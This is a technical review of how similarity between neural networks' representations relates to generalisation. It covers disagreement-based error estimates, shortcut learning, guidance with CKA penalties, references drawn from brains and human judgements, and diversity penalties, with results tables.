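For networks trained in the usual way, agreement between networks can closely match their accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and counted how often their predicted labels differed on test images, which doesn't require the correct labels. If both networks have an error rate of 20%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images (if they make identical mistakes) to 40% (if they never get the same image wrong). In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

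The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also tracked smaller differences in error between networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes, with R² generally above 0.85. R² was that high partly because the comparison mixed networks trained with and without data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals). Within either group, R² was around 0.7.

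Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average, if the ensemble is *calibrated*. The ensemble is a large number of networks trained with different seeds, each of which classifies the same pictures. It is calibrated if, among pictures that 90% of the networks classify as a cow, 90% are cows, and likewise for every other percentage.

The proof for two classes is short:

1. Take all the pictures that a share q of the networks call a cow.
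2. Two networks picked at random disagree on such a picture if one says cow and the other camel, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. By calibration, a share q of these pictures are cows. The networks that vote camel get them wrong, so the error rate on them is 1 − q.
4. The other 1 − q are camels, and the error rate on them is q.
5. The average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement.

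If q is 0.9, for example, disagreement and error are both 18%. Calibration makes the true labels statistically similar to another network's predictions, so a network disagrees with another network as often as it disagrees with the true labels. When calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of the calibration error. For networks that differed only in initial weights, the gap was 0.030 and the bound was 0.098.

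In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue that calibration explains less than it appears to. The disagreement rate is just the error the ensemble would have if its vote shares matched the true label frequencies, so assuming calibration comes close to assuming the conclusion. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on data similar to the training data.

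Jiang and colleagues tested the method under distribution shift using PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches with the same seven classes in each style. They trained networks on one style and tested them on every style. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. So the method sometimes works out of distribution, but the disagreement rate alone isn't enough to tell when.

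### When every seed takes the same shortcut

The cow and camel example shows how badly disagreement can fail. The table covers pairs of idealised networks trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The memorising networks guess independently on every new picture. The error is the average for the pair.

| Pair of networks | Ordinary new pictures: disagreement | error | Cows on sand, camels on grass: disagreement | error |
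|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the animal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both use the background | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both memorise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One uses the animal, one the background | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Disagreement identifies the memorising pair. But two networks that use the background agree on every picture, including those they get wrong. Both label a camel on grass as a cow, so treating their share of votes as confidence gives 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

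How well disagreement estimates error depends on how many networks take the shortcut. If half the networks use the animal and half use the background, two networks picked at random disagree on 50% of the swapped pictures, and the average error is also 50%, so the estimate is correct. If simplicity bias leads nine in ten to use the background, disagreement is only 18% but the average error is 90%, so the estimate is worst when the bias is strongest.

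Similarity between representations has the same weakness. Two networks that respond only to the background have a CKA of 1 on all four pictures, and so do two that respond only to the animal. CKA's success in Klabunde and colleagues' shortcut test on images also suggests that high similarity can come from a shared shortcut as well as from a shared good solution.

The contrast between true and random labels therefore supports only a narrow inference. Several networks may have memorised their training data if their later layers are dissimilar. Networks with similar later layers have probably learned a common pattern, but that pattern could stop working when the data change.

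### Why good networks might converge

Some researchers argue that similarity indicates more than this, because there are only a few good solutions and good networks must end up close to one of them.

*Model stitching* is one way to look for such convergence. A researcher joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another with a small connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the originals, then a simple transformation can convert the first network's representation into one that the second network's late layers can use. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, list stitching among the methods that have found strong agreement between early layers and some convergence in later ones.

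Stitching results depend on the test images as much as similarity scores do. On the cow and camel training pictures, the signals for "animal" and "background" are identical. One could therefore stitch early layers that detect only grass and sand to late layers from a network that uses the animal, and the combined network would still score 100% on those pictures but fail on a cow on sand.

The broader *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it, is that models become more alike as they improve, even if they differ in architecture, training data and objective, and that they may be converging on a common representation of the world. The vision and language models whose scores Gröger and colleagues recalibrated are the hypothesis's best-known example.

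The evidence for this convergence depends heavily on which similarity score is used. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split between nearest-neighbour scores and CKA that Gröger and colleagues found after correcting inflated scores. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the image captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same type are. The trend is most robust for nearest-neighbour scores, which can't easily serve as a penalty, so these results aren't very encouraging for using similarity as a regulariser.

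The same problem arises here as with width, because more capable models tend to be larger and to have seen more data, and either could increase similarity by itself. Convergence also doesn't show that the models' shared representation is accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that structural similarity can't distinguish an accurate representation from error or "merely correlated structure". If most photographs of cows show grass and most captions about cows mention fields, a vision model and a language model could converge on associating cows with grass.

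### Contravariance Theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the most precise argument for convergence. It develops an earlier, informal idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task must be more alike.

Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two kinds of alignment. Layers from two networks are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's for every input in the task. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in one network has its own matching unit in the other, up to rescaling. For hard tasks, weak alignment can force strong alignment, even though weak alignment sounds much easier to achieve.

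The reason is the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU, a common choice for this step, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so each unit's response has a bend at zero. A unit is *used* if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Each used unit produces a bend in the next layer's activations, and a linear map can't remove that bend or move it to different inputs. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinear step, their bends must occur at the same inputs, and the units that produce them must match.

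Let d be the number of units in a layer, and m the smallest number of used units with which the layer can solve the task to a given loss. The theorem is that, if two networks achieve that loss and are weakly aligned at this layer and the next,

share of units that match one to one ≥ m / d

If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match. A second theorem covers *minimal* networks, roughly those without redundant units. In these networks, weak alignment at the last layer forces alignment at the layer before it, and so on back through the network. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Other versions of both theorems allow for approximate alignment.

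If its assumptions hold, the theory explains why networks that solve the same hard task would become alike, but it doesn't show that making networks alike would help them solve it. The theorems derive similarity from a low loss on a given set of inputs, and they apply equally to two networks that achieve that loss with a shortcut. A good shortcut also makes the task easy. If one background-detecting unit is enough to separate the training pictures, m is at most 1, and the first theorem guarantees a match for at most one unit in a layer of 512.

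Memorising thousands of random labels is hard, and Attri and Guth found that it took larger networks as the training set grew. Yet the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained to memorise random labels had very different hidden layers on the training images, even though their outputs on those images matched. This suggests that a difficult training set isn't enough to make networks converge on similar representations. It doesn't contradict the theorems, because nobody has shown that those networks were minimal. Yamins and Nayebi list as open questions how close real networks are to minimal and whether training tends to end up among the exceptions.

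### Similarity that does not come from the solution

Kapoor and colleagues challenge the idea that networks become similar because they find the same solution. They trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, varying only the random seed within each pair, and compared them after each epoch (one pass through the training data). For their main similarity score, they rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the correlation.

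Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the eventual similarity appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The same was true when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, and when they used networks trained without labels. They conclude that common input statistics and architecture drive most of the convergence, rather than the final solution to the task, but acknowledge that their scores might miss small later changes that matter for the task. Even so, if most of a similarity score reflects what any network of that type learns in its first pass through the images, a penalty based on it may be only weakly related to the solution the network reaches.

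Networks can also be similar because their training sets overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that two networks disagreed on 34.8% of test images when they had different initial weights and different training images, and on 30.7% when only the initial weights differed. Test error was almost the same in both cases, so training on the same images made the networks agree more without making them more accurate. Overlap isn't necessary for agreement, though. When Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into separate parts, networks trained on different parts still learned the test images in almost the same order.

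Kapoor and colleagues also compared networks on 17 altered versions of ImageNet-style images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Early layers stayed about as similar across networks as on ordinary images, but later layers became less similar, with larger drops on datasets where the networks were less accurate.

This result links similarity to out-of-distribution performance across datasets, not across networks. It shows that a given pair of networks is less similar on images that both classify less accurately. Low similarity on unlabelled images could therefore serve as a warning that accuracy has dropped. Using similarity as a regulariser would require evidence that, on the same images, networks more similar to a reference are more accurate than networks less similar to it.

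### Noise, sample size and alignment

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, argue that alignment and accuracy can come apart altogether. Their simplest case has an exact solution. The correct answers are a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise, and two linear networks each learn from their own n noisy examples. Let SNR be the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance, and let α = n/d. When α is greater than 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

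ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

With twice as many examples as inputs, ρ is 0.5 at an SNR of 1 and 0.83 at an SNR of 5. At α = 1, the *interpolation threshold*, the network has just enough freedom to fit every example. As α approaches this threshold, ρ falls to zero and the test error rises sharply. The alignment measure rises with ρ and reflects how well one network's nearest neighbours predict the other's.

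Umar and Laio point out that, when α is greater than 1, networks trained at different SNRs have the same test error but different alignment. This is true, but it depends on measuring error in absolute units. The standard formula for the average squared error in this setting, beyond the noise itself, is the noise variance divided by α − 1, which doesn't depend on the strength of the signal. Dividing it by the signal's variance gives a relative error e = 1/(SNR × (α − 1)), and the formula for ρ becomes

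ρ = 1 / (1 + e)

In this part of the model, relative error completely determines alignment, and networks that are more alike are also more accurate relative to the signal. This example of similarity being decoupled from generalisation is therefore weaker than it first appears.

Another of their comparisons is less open to this objection. They trained linear and ReLU networks on the same data, where the correct rule was linear. The linear network almost always had the lower test error, even though the ReLU network's representation contained more information about the linear network's than the other way round. A symmetric score such as CKA couldn't detect this difference in information, because it gives the same value in both directions.

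On CIFAR-10, Umar and Laio trained pairs of identical networks on separate subsets of the images, randomising varying shares of the training labels. More label noise reduced alignment, which was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where test error peaked. Alignment and accuracy mostly rose and fell together in these experiments, but the quality and quantity of the data could explain changes in both, just as width could in Morcos and colleagues' experiment.

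### What would show causation

To show that similarity causes generalisation, an experiment has to change similarity while keeping width, architecture, training data and training time fixed, and then measure accuracy on new data. Adding a matching penalty does this, but a gain in accuracy wouldn't be enough to show that similarity caused it, because the penalty also gives the new network information about what the reference has learned, and almost any extra term in the loss might have some regularising effect.

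Running the same penalty with different references would help separate these explanations. One reference could be a network that generalises, another a network that memorised random labels, and a third a network that relies on a known shortcut. If similarity helps whatever the reference is, all three should improve accuracy. If the benefit comes from the reference's useful features, only the network that generalises should help much, and the shortcut network should reduce accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. A fourth version could pair each image with the reference's activations for a different, randomly chosen image. Those activations carry no information about the right image, so any gain must come from a general effect of the penalty.

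The experiment would also need to confirm that the penalty increased similarity on held-out inputs, not just on training batches. If stronger penalties increased similarity but not accuracy, that would be evidence against a causal effect. The test data would also have to include inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models would be a good place to start, since they differed only by seed but varied widely in accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped. One could first check whether models with representations more similar to the best model's also scored higher. Width couldn't explain such a correlation, because all the models have the same width. One could then train new models to match the best model's representations. This would be harder on a new task, because identifying the best model requires labelled test examples like McCoy and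 colleagues' swapped sentences.

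## Training a network to match a reference

To make a new network resemble a reference, researchers record the reference's representations of some inputs and train the new network on the loss

total loss = task loss + λ Σᵢ (1 − s(Xᵢ, Rᵢ))

where Xᵢ is the new network's representation at the i-th matched layer, Rᵢ is the reference's, and s is a similarity score such as CKA. The reference stays fixed, and only the new network's weights change.

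This leaves open what to use as the reference, which layers to match, how large λ should be, and whether to keep the penalty until training ends. The choice of reference probably matters most. Researchers have used trained networks, untrained networks, recordings from mouse brains, and people's judgements of which pictures are alike.

### Guidance

Subramaniam and colleagues call their version *guidance* and the reference network the *guide*. They apply it to networks that are badly suited to their task. In a *fully connected network*, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so the design doesn't reflect that neighbouring pixels are related. A *convolutional network* does reflect this, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Guidance is meant to give the fully connected network some of the convolutional network's advantages without changing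 its design.

Each training step works like this:

1. Feed the same batch of 256 inputs to both networks and record their activations.
2. Pair each of the guide's layers with a layer at about the same relative depth in the new network.
3. Compute 1 − CKA for each pair and add up the results.
4. Add this sum to the task loss and update the new network's weights.

This version has no λ. Each pair of layers can add at most 1 to the loss, so 18 pairs can add as much as 18. By comparison, a network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a task loss of about 6.9. Matching more layers therefore also makes the penalty larger relative to the task loss, which may be part of why it worked better.

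The table shows the results, averaged over five seeds, with the learning rate tuned separately for each setting. Top-5 accuracy is how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses, so random guessing scores 0.5%. The copying task is to reproduce a sequence of numbers, and the parity task is to decide whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a language model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can access earlier items directly.

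| New network | Test | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers | ImageNet top-5 | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% | 89.24% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers | ImageNet top-5 | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% | 89.24% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | ImageNet top-5 | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% | 92.99% |
| Recurrent | Copying | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% | 96.98% |
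| Transformer | Parity | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Perplexity, smaller test | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 | 34.15 |
| Recurrent | Perplexity, larger test | 89.13 | 36.91 | 47.17 | 33.10 |

Subramaniam and colleagues added the last row, a larger language-modelling test, in the final version of the work. It is the most impressive result, since the guided recurrent network performs nearly as well as its Transformer guide. The 50-layer fully connected network improves by a large factor but is still a very poor classifier. The parity gain is less than two standard errors, so it could be noise.

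All of these are in-distribution results, so nothing in the table shows whether a guided network copes better when the data change.

Most of the experiments also show guidance helping with optimisation, which is a different problem from choosing among solutions that fit the training data equally well. The wide fully connected network, the convolutional network and the recurrent language models did badly without a guide because training stalled before they fitted the training data. (The convolutional network was a ResNet-50 without its *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Without them, gradients shrink as they pass back through a deep network.) Overfitting was a main problem only for the 50-layer fully connected network, whose loss on held-out data rose while its training loss fell.

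### Why an untrained guide can help

An untrained ResNet-18 scores 0.24% on ImageNet, no better than guessing, yet it was a better guide for the 50-layer network than a trained one. An untrained guide was also better on the copying task, but trained guides were better in the other five rows.

Subramaniam and colleagues' explanation is that an architecture has its own biases, even with random weights. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so two photographs with similar local patterns tend to get similar representations before any training. A CKA penalty can pass this pattern of similarities on to a network with a different design. *Knowledge distillation*, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, can't do this. According to *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, MIT CSAIL's account of its own work, distillation from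 an untrained teacher failed completely.

Another experiment suggests that guidance also helps in a simpler way. Subramaniam and colleagues fed the new network photographs but fed the untrained guide random noise. The guide's activations then contained no information about the photographs, much like a control that pairs each image with activations for a different image. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary guidance, but the 50-layer network still avoided overfitting and was much more accurate than with no guide.

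The way CKA is calculated could plausibly explain this. Suppose the guide represents all 256 noise images as equally different from one another. The CKA is then 1 if a layer of the new network keeps its 256 photographs equally far apart, but at most 1/√255, or about 0.06, if the layer arranges them along a single direction. The penalty would therefore push the network to spread its representations out, whatever the photographs showed. This could help a very deep network, since Nguyen and colleagues found that such networks often have layers dominated by one direction. So at least part of the benefit may come from a general effect on the activations rather than from resembling a network that performs well on images.

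The guide is also needed only briefly. When Subramaniam and colleagues removed it from the 50-layer network after 150 steps, the network still didn't overfit. At 256 photographs per step, that is about 3% of the first of 100 passes through ImageNet. In the final version, 300 steps of matching an untrained ResNet before ordinary training were enough. MIT CSAIL describes this warm-up as using random noise for inputs. This suggests that guidance moves the weights to a better starting point for ordinary training. It fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that networks acquire most of their similarity very early in training.

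To check whether guided networks take on the character of their guides, Subramaniam and colleagues measured *error consistency*, which is how much two networks' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent networks would both be right or both be wrong on a share

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the inputs. If the observed share is c_obs, then

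κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two networks with 80% accuracy, c_exp is 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of inputs, κ is 0.5.

ResNet-18 guided one copy of the 50-layer network, and a vision Transformer guided another. The guided copies had the same error consistency (κ) with each other as the two guides had, whereas unguided copies had a very different κ. This is evidence that the choice of guide affects which mistakes a network makes, not only how many. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because two networks can be as consistent with each other as their guides are and still fail on different images from those guides.

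The effect doesn't depend on CKA. With a similarity score that correlates the two networks' distances between pairs of inputs, the 50-layer network reached 11.02% with a trained guide and 11.74% with an untrained one. The large advantage the untrained guide had under CKA almost disappeared, so which guide is better may depend on the similarity score.

### References taken from brains and people

Random noise and tiny changes to an image can ruin a network's predictions but hardly affect human or animal vision. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried to transfer some of this stability from mice to neural networks. They showed mice greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Mouse neurons' responses to the same photograph vary considerably between showings, and most photographs appeared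 only once, so they trained a small network to predict the responses and used its predictions as a cleaner substitute for the recordings.

This gave them a similarity score for each pair among 5,000 photographs. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with an added penalty for each pair of the mouse photographs:

α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

S_network is the cosine similarity between the network's representations of the two photographs, S_mouse is the corresponding score from the mice, and arctanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1. The network has to match the mice on photographs outside its classification task, which is useful because the penalty is meant to supply information the training set lacks.

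Li and colleagues learned the weighting of five layers during training, and usually all the weight went to a single layer, most often one fairly early in the network. The penalty made almost no difference when its own weight, α, was 2, and robustness rose steadily with larger values. The main experiments used α = 20.

The network matched to mice classified about 50% of pictures correctly at the highest noise level, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, and lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures. This is an out-of-distribution gain, though adding noise is a different kind of shift from reversing a shortcut.

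As controls, one network was trained to match the mouse similarity scores after a random shuffle, and another to match a layer of VGG-19, a standard image network. Both became more robust to noise than the ordinary network, but less so than the network matched to the real mouse scores. Matching the raw recordings, without the cleaning step, didn't give the same improvement.

Li and colleagues also measured the smallest deliberate change to a picture that would make each network misclassify it. The median Euclidean size of this change was 0.09 for the unregularised network, 0.11 for both controls and 0.13 for the network matched to mice. About half the gain therefore appeared even when the reference had no information about which photographs mice see as alike. The rest is better evidence that matching to mice helped. When size was measured by the largest change to any one pixel, the mouse-matched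 network reached 0.0034, far below the 0.029 of a network trained specifically to resist such attacks.

People are a more natural reference for recognising objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used *odd-one-out* judgements, where a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Collecting enough judgements to train a large network directly would be very expensive, so they built a stand-in:

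1. They took a large pretrained image model and learned a linear transformation of its representations that made its odd-one-out choices, and its uncertainty about them, resemble people's. This became the teacher.
2. They grouped ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations, then drew sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, they converted the teacher's three pairwise similarities into probabilities and trained a student network to produce the same ones.

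The teacher chose the same picture as people in 61.7% of test cases. Because people's choices are inconsistent, no model could match them in more than about 66.7%. The students were already pretrained, and a second penalty kept their weights close to their starting values, so this method is fine-tuning, unlike guidance.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the students with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen network's representations. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved for every model on four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

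These are the best out-of-distribution results described so far for a matching penalty. But comparing a student before and after training doesn't show how much of the gain comes from human judgements. The teacher is a strong image model, and a student might benefit from matching it even if it hadn't been adjusted to fit them. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human judgements contain errors and contradictions, which a technical system shouldn't necessarily copy.

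Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result for language models in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They report that training models to give the right answers to moral questions left the models' representations of moral categories unchanged. Correcting those representations made the models more robust to adversarial attacks.

### Agreement without a fixed reference

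In *mutual learning*, several networks train at the same time and serve as references for one another. Each network's loss includes a term for the correct labels and a term that grows as its predicted probabilities depart from the others'. *Co-distillation* extends this to large training runs spread over many machines, where each network's outputs can be compared with those of slightly outdated copies of the other networks. Both methods normally match outputs, not hidden layers.

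Peers can be useful because their probabilities contain more information than a label does. If a network gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a cow and an 8% chance of being a horse, the 8% indicates that the animal looks a little like a horse. But this doesn't help much with the cow and camel problem. The animal and background networks already agree on the training pictures, so the agreement term is zero and has no effect on either.

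Adding unlabelled pictures of cows on sand would make the two networks disagree, but the penalty doesn't indicate which one is right. Suppose each network gives a score that is positive for cow and negative for camel, and the penalty is the squared difference between the scores. If the animal network gives a cow on sand a score of 2, the background network gives it −4, and both scores move at the same rate, they meet at their average, −1. Both networks then classify the cow as a camel because the background network was more confident. The scores in a larger group would also meet at their average, so if simplicity bias has led nine networks in ten to use the background, the tenth will probably end up using it too.

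Training networks to agree also makes their disagreement less useful as a warning of error. Jiang and colleagues estimated test error from how often independently trained networks disagreed. If the networks are instead trained to agree, disagreement can fall while test error stays the same.

Other regularisers can make networks more alike without comparing them. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes experiments at Harvard with 3,400 small recurrent networks trained on four tasks, such as remembering a value across a delay or tracking position from a series of movements. *Solution degeneracy* is the variation among networks that have learned the same task equally well. The experiments measured it in the networks' weights, dynamics (how their hidden activity changes over time), and behaviour on sequences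 twice as long as those in training.

Two structural regularisers reduced degeneracy on all three measures. One pushed many weights to zero, and the other restricted the networks' activity to a few main patterns. Huang and Rajan suggest that both remove features irrelevant to the task, leaving fewer ways for networks trained from different seeds to differ.

The regularisers made the networks' out-of-distribution behaviour more uniform, but average performance could have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The measure is the spread of the networks' responses, and fifty networks that all failed on the longer sequences in exactly the same way would have no spread.

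Another of the Harvard results shows that making networks more uniform on the training task doesn't reliably make them more uniform outside it. *Feature learning* is the extent to which training reshapes a network's representations instead of leaving it to rely on the random features it started with. Increasing it made the networks' dynamics on the training task more alike, but their behaviour on longer sequences less alike. Huang and Rajan suspect that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training task and become oversensitive to changes in it.

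The most common solution is not always the best one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks penalised for resembling earlier ones sometimes did better on difficult out-of-distribution tests.

### When the reference relies on a shortcut

The main objection to matching is that two networks can agree because they rely on the same shortcut, which the penalty then reinforces. This problem is hard to see in the simplest version of the cow and camel example, because the network that recognises the animal and the one that recognises the background have a CKA of 1 on the training pictures.

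Real pictures contain other details, and these make the reference matter. Suppose the animals in the training set may be standing or lying down, and the ground may be bright or dim. Together with the two classes, cows on grass and camels on sand, this makes eight equally common kinds of picture. A reference that looks at the background has one column for grass or sand and another for bright or dim. Now compare two new networks with it:

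| New network | What its columns represent | Training accuracy | CKA with the reference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the animal | cow or camel; standing or lying | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5λ |
| Looks at the background | grass or sand; bright or dim | 100% | 1 | 0 |

For the animal network, only the first columns match. If each column uses 1 and −1 for its two values, X'Y has a single nonzero entry of 8, and ||X'X|| and ||Y'Y|| are both 8√2, so CKA is 64/128 = 0.5. Both networks fit the labels perfectly, so the task loss doesn't favour either. Any positive λ favours the shortcut. (Representing the ground doesn't force a network to use it when classifying, but it makes the shortcut readily available.)

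None of the experiments above matched a network to a reference with a known shortcut, so they don't show how strong this effect is in practice. The error-consistency result is a reason to take it seriously, because a network that picks up its guide's pattern of mistakes could well pick up the guide's shortcuts too.

The same calculation also provides the best reply to the objection. If the reference relies on the animal instead, the last two columns of the table swap values, and any positive λ favours the animal network. Both solutions fit the training labels equally well, so a reference with better biases or outside information can determine which one the network learns.

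In a real example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, an image model originally represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After training on the human-like similarity judgements, it placed lizards closer to other animals. People know that a lizard on a leaf is more like a dog than like a leaf, and a network trained on cows in pastures lacks this kind of knowledge.

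A better architecture is less likely to be enough. An untrained convolutional guide may help a fully connected network process photographs, but it contains no information about whether the animal or the grass matters. The four standard architectures that Shah and colleagues trained on MNIST-CIFAR all used the digits and ignored the photographs, so borrowing the biases of one of them would probably lead to the same shortcut.

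The reply also requires someone to find a reference that doesn't share the shortcut, and anyone who already has such a network may not need a second one unless the first is too slow or too large. References from brains and people avoid this circularity, because nobody can deploy a mouse's visual cortex or a set of odd-one-out judgements as a classifier. If someone has already identified the shortcut, though, collecting a few labelled photographs of cows on beaches would almost certainly take less work than obtaining a reference.

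## Training a network to differ from earlier ones

A diversity penalty doesn't need a good reference network. It only needs a network that has already learned the obvious solution, which ordinary training supplies. The usual procedure is sequential:

1. Train one network on the task loss alone, then freeze its weights.
2. Train a second network on the task loss plus λ × s(X₂, X₁), where X₁ and X₂ are the two networks' representations of the current batch and s is a similarity score.
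3. Freeze the second network, train a third with a penalty for resembling either of the first two, and so on.

The frozen networks still have to process every batch, because the score compares activations on the same inputs.

In the earlier cow and camel training set, the animals stand or lie down and the ground is bright or dim. If the first network classifies by the background, a second network that does so in the same way has a CKA of 1 with it and a penalty of λ. A second network that classifies by the animal has a CKA of 0.5 and half the penalty. Both fit the labels, so any positive λ favours the animal network. With the same reference network, a matching penalty favoured the background network.

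But a network that uses whether the ground is grass or sand and whether the sky is clear or cloudy also has a CKA of 0.5 with the first network. The penalty discourages the new network from copying the first, but it doesn't favour using the animal over using a different mixture of background details.

Researchers hope for three benefits from this procedure, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. They can average the networks' predictions to get a better ensemble. They can join the networks' representations and train a new classifier on this richer set of features. Or they can use one of the later networks alone, hoping it generalises better than the first. Averaging requires only the training data, but a new classifier requires labelled examples of the new task, and using one network requires a way to choose it.

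### Why the networks train in turn

One could instead train all the networks at once and penalise every pair for being alike. Yunis avoids this because joint training can easily collapse to poor solutions. The main evidence comes from *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), in which Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues trained ensembles directly on the loss of their averaged prediction. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18s trained this way reached 62.74% accuracy, against 68.10% for five trained independently. Independent training also did better with all seven other architectures they tried.

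They call the cause *learner collusion*. Suppose two networks both correctly predict 10 for a numerical problem. If one drifts to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still 10 and the ensemble's loss is still zero, so training doesn't correct them. Diversity, measured by the variance of the predictions, has risen from 0 to 25, but neither network has learned anything new. Their errors cancel on the training data but cancel less well on new data, where the ensemble gets worse.

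This experiment concerned predictions, so a penalty on hidden layers might not fail in the same way. Freezing the earlier networks removes the risk anyway, because they can't change to make a later network score as different. It also guarantees that the set contains one ordinary network. However, training takes longer, because ten networks that depend on one another can't train in parallel.

A new network trained after several frozen ones has to differ from all of them. Wald and colleagues join the earlier networks' activations into one wide table and penalise the new network for being predictable from any combination of those activations. Yunis picks one earlier network at random for each batch, because comparing against all of them at every step would take too much memory or disk space.

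### Choosing the layer and the weight

Wald and colleagues penalised single layers, which reduced similarity most in the middle of the network, and also tried penalising several layers at once. Using several layers spread the effect over more of the network but weakened it at each layer, because they averaged the penalty over the layers. Yunis began by penalising every layer of a ResNet-18, then tried different subsets and got the best results from the second convolution in each block.

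λ has no standard value. Wald and colleagues mostly used 1, while Yunis tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 and settled on 10. Yunis's networks had ten classes, so giving each class equal probability produces a task loss of about 2.3, while a penalty of 10 × CKA can reach 10. Early in training, the penalty can therefore contribute more to the total loss than the task loss does.

Too large a weight can ruin a network while making the diversity figures look excellent. Wald and colleagues penalised the correlation between the new network's first-layer activations and their best linear prediction from the old network, with a weight of λ = 4. The new network's accuracy averaged 36.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so some of the runs had evidently collapsed. Its error consistency with the old network (κ, the overlap in their mistakes beyond chance) fell to 0.02,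 close to the value for independent networks, but only because a network that guesses makes mistakes unrelated to any other network's.

Raising λ only until accuracy on held-out data starts to drop guards against collapse. However, this doesn't establish whether λ is large enough to steer the network away from a shortcut, because the animal and background networks have the same held-out accuracy.

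### Averaging the predictions

Wald and colleagues ran the clearest test of the first benefit. They trained sequences of up to five ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, repeated each sequence with five seeds, and tuned the other training settings on ordinary networks before adding any penalty. The table gives results for explained variance with λ = 1. The middle three columns are for sequences of two networks.

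| Penalised layer | Error consistency (κ) | Newest network's accuracy | Accuracy of two averaged | Accuracy of five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random ensemble) | 0.52 | 94.71% | 95.44% | 95.94% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 94.43% | 95.58% | 96.13% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 94.33% | 95.54% | 95.98% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 94.40% | 95.57% | 96.10% |
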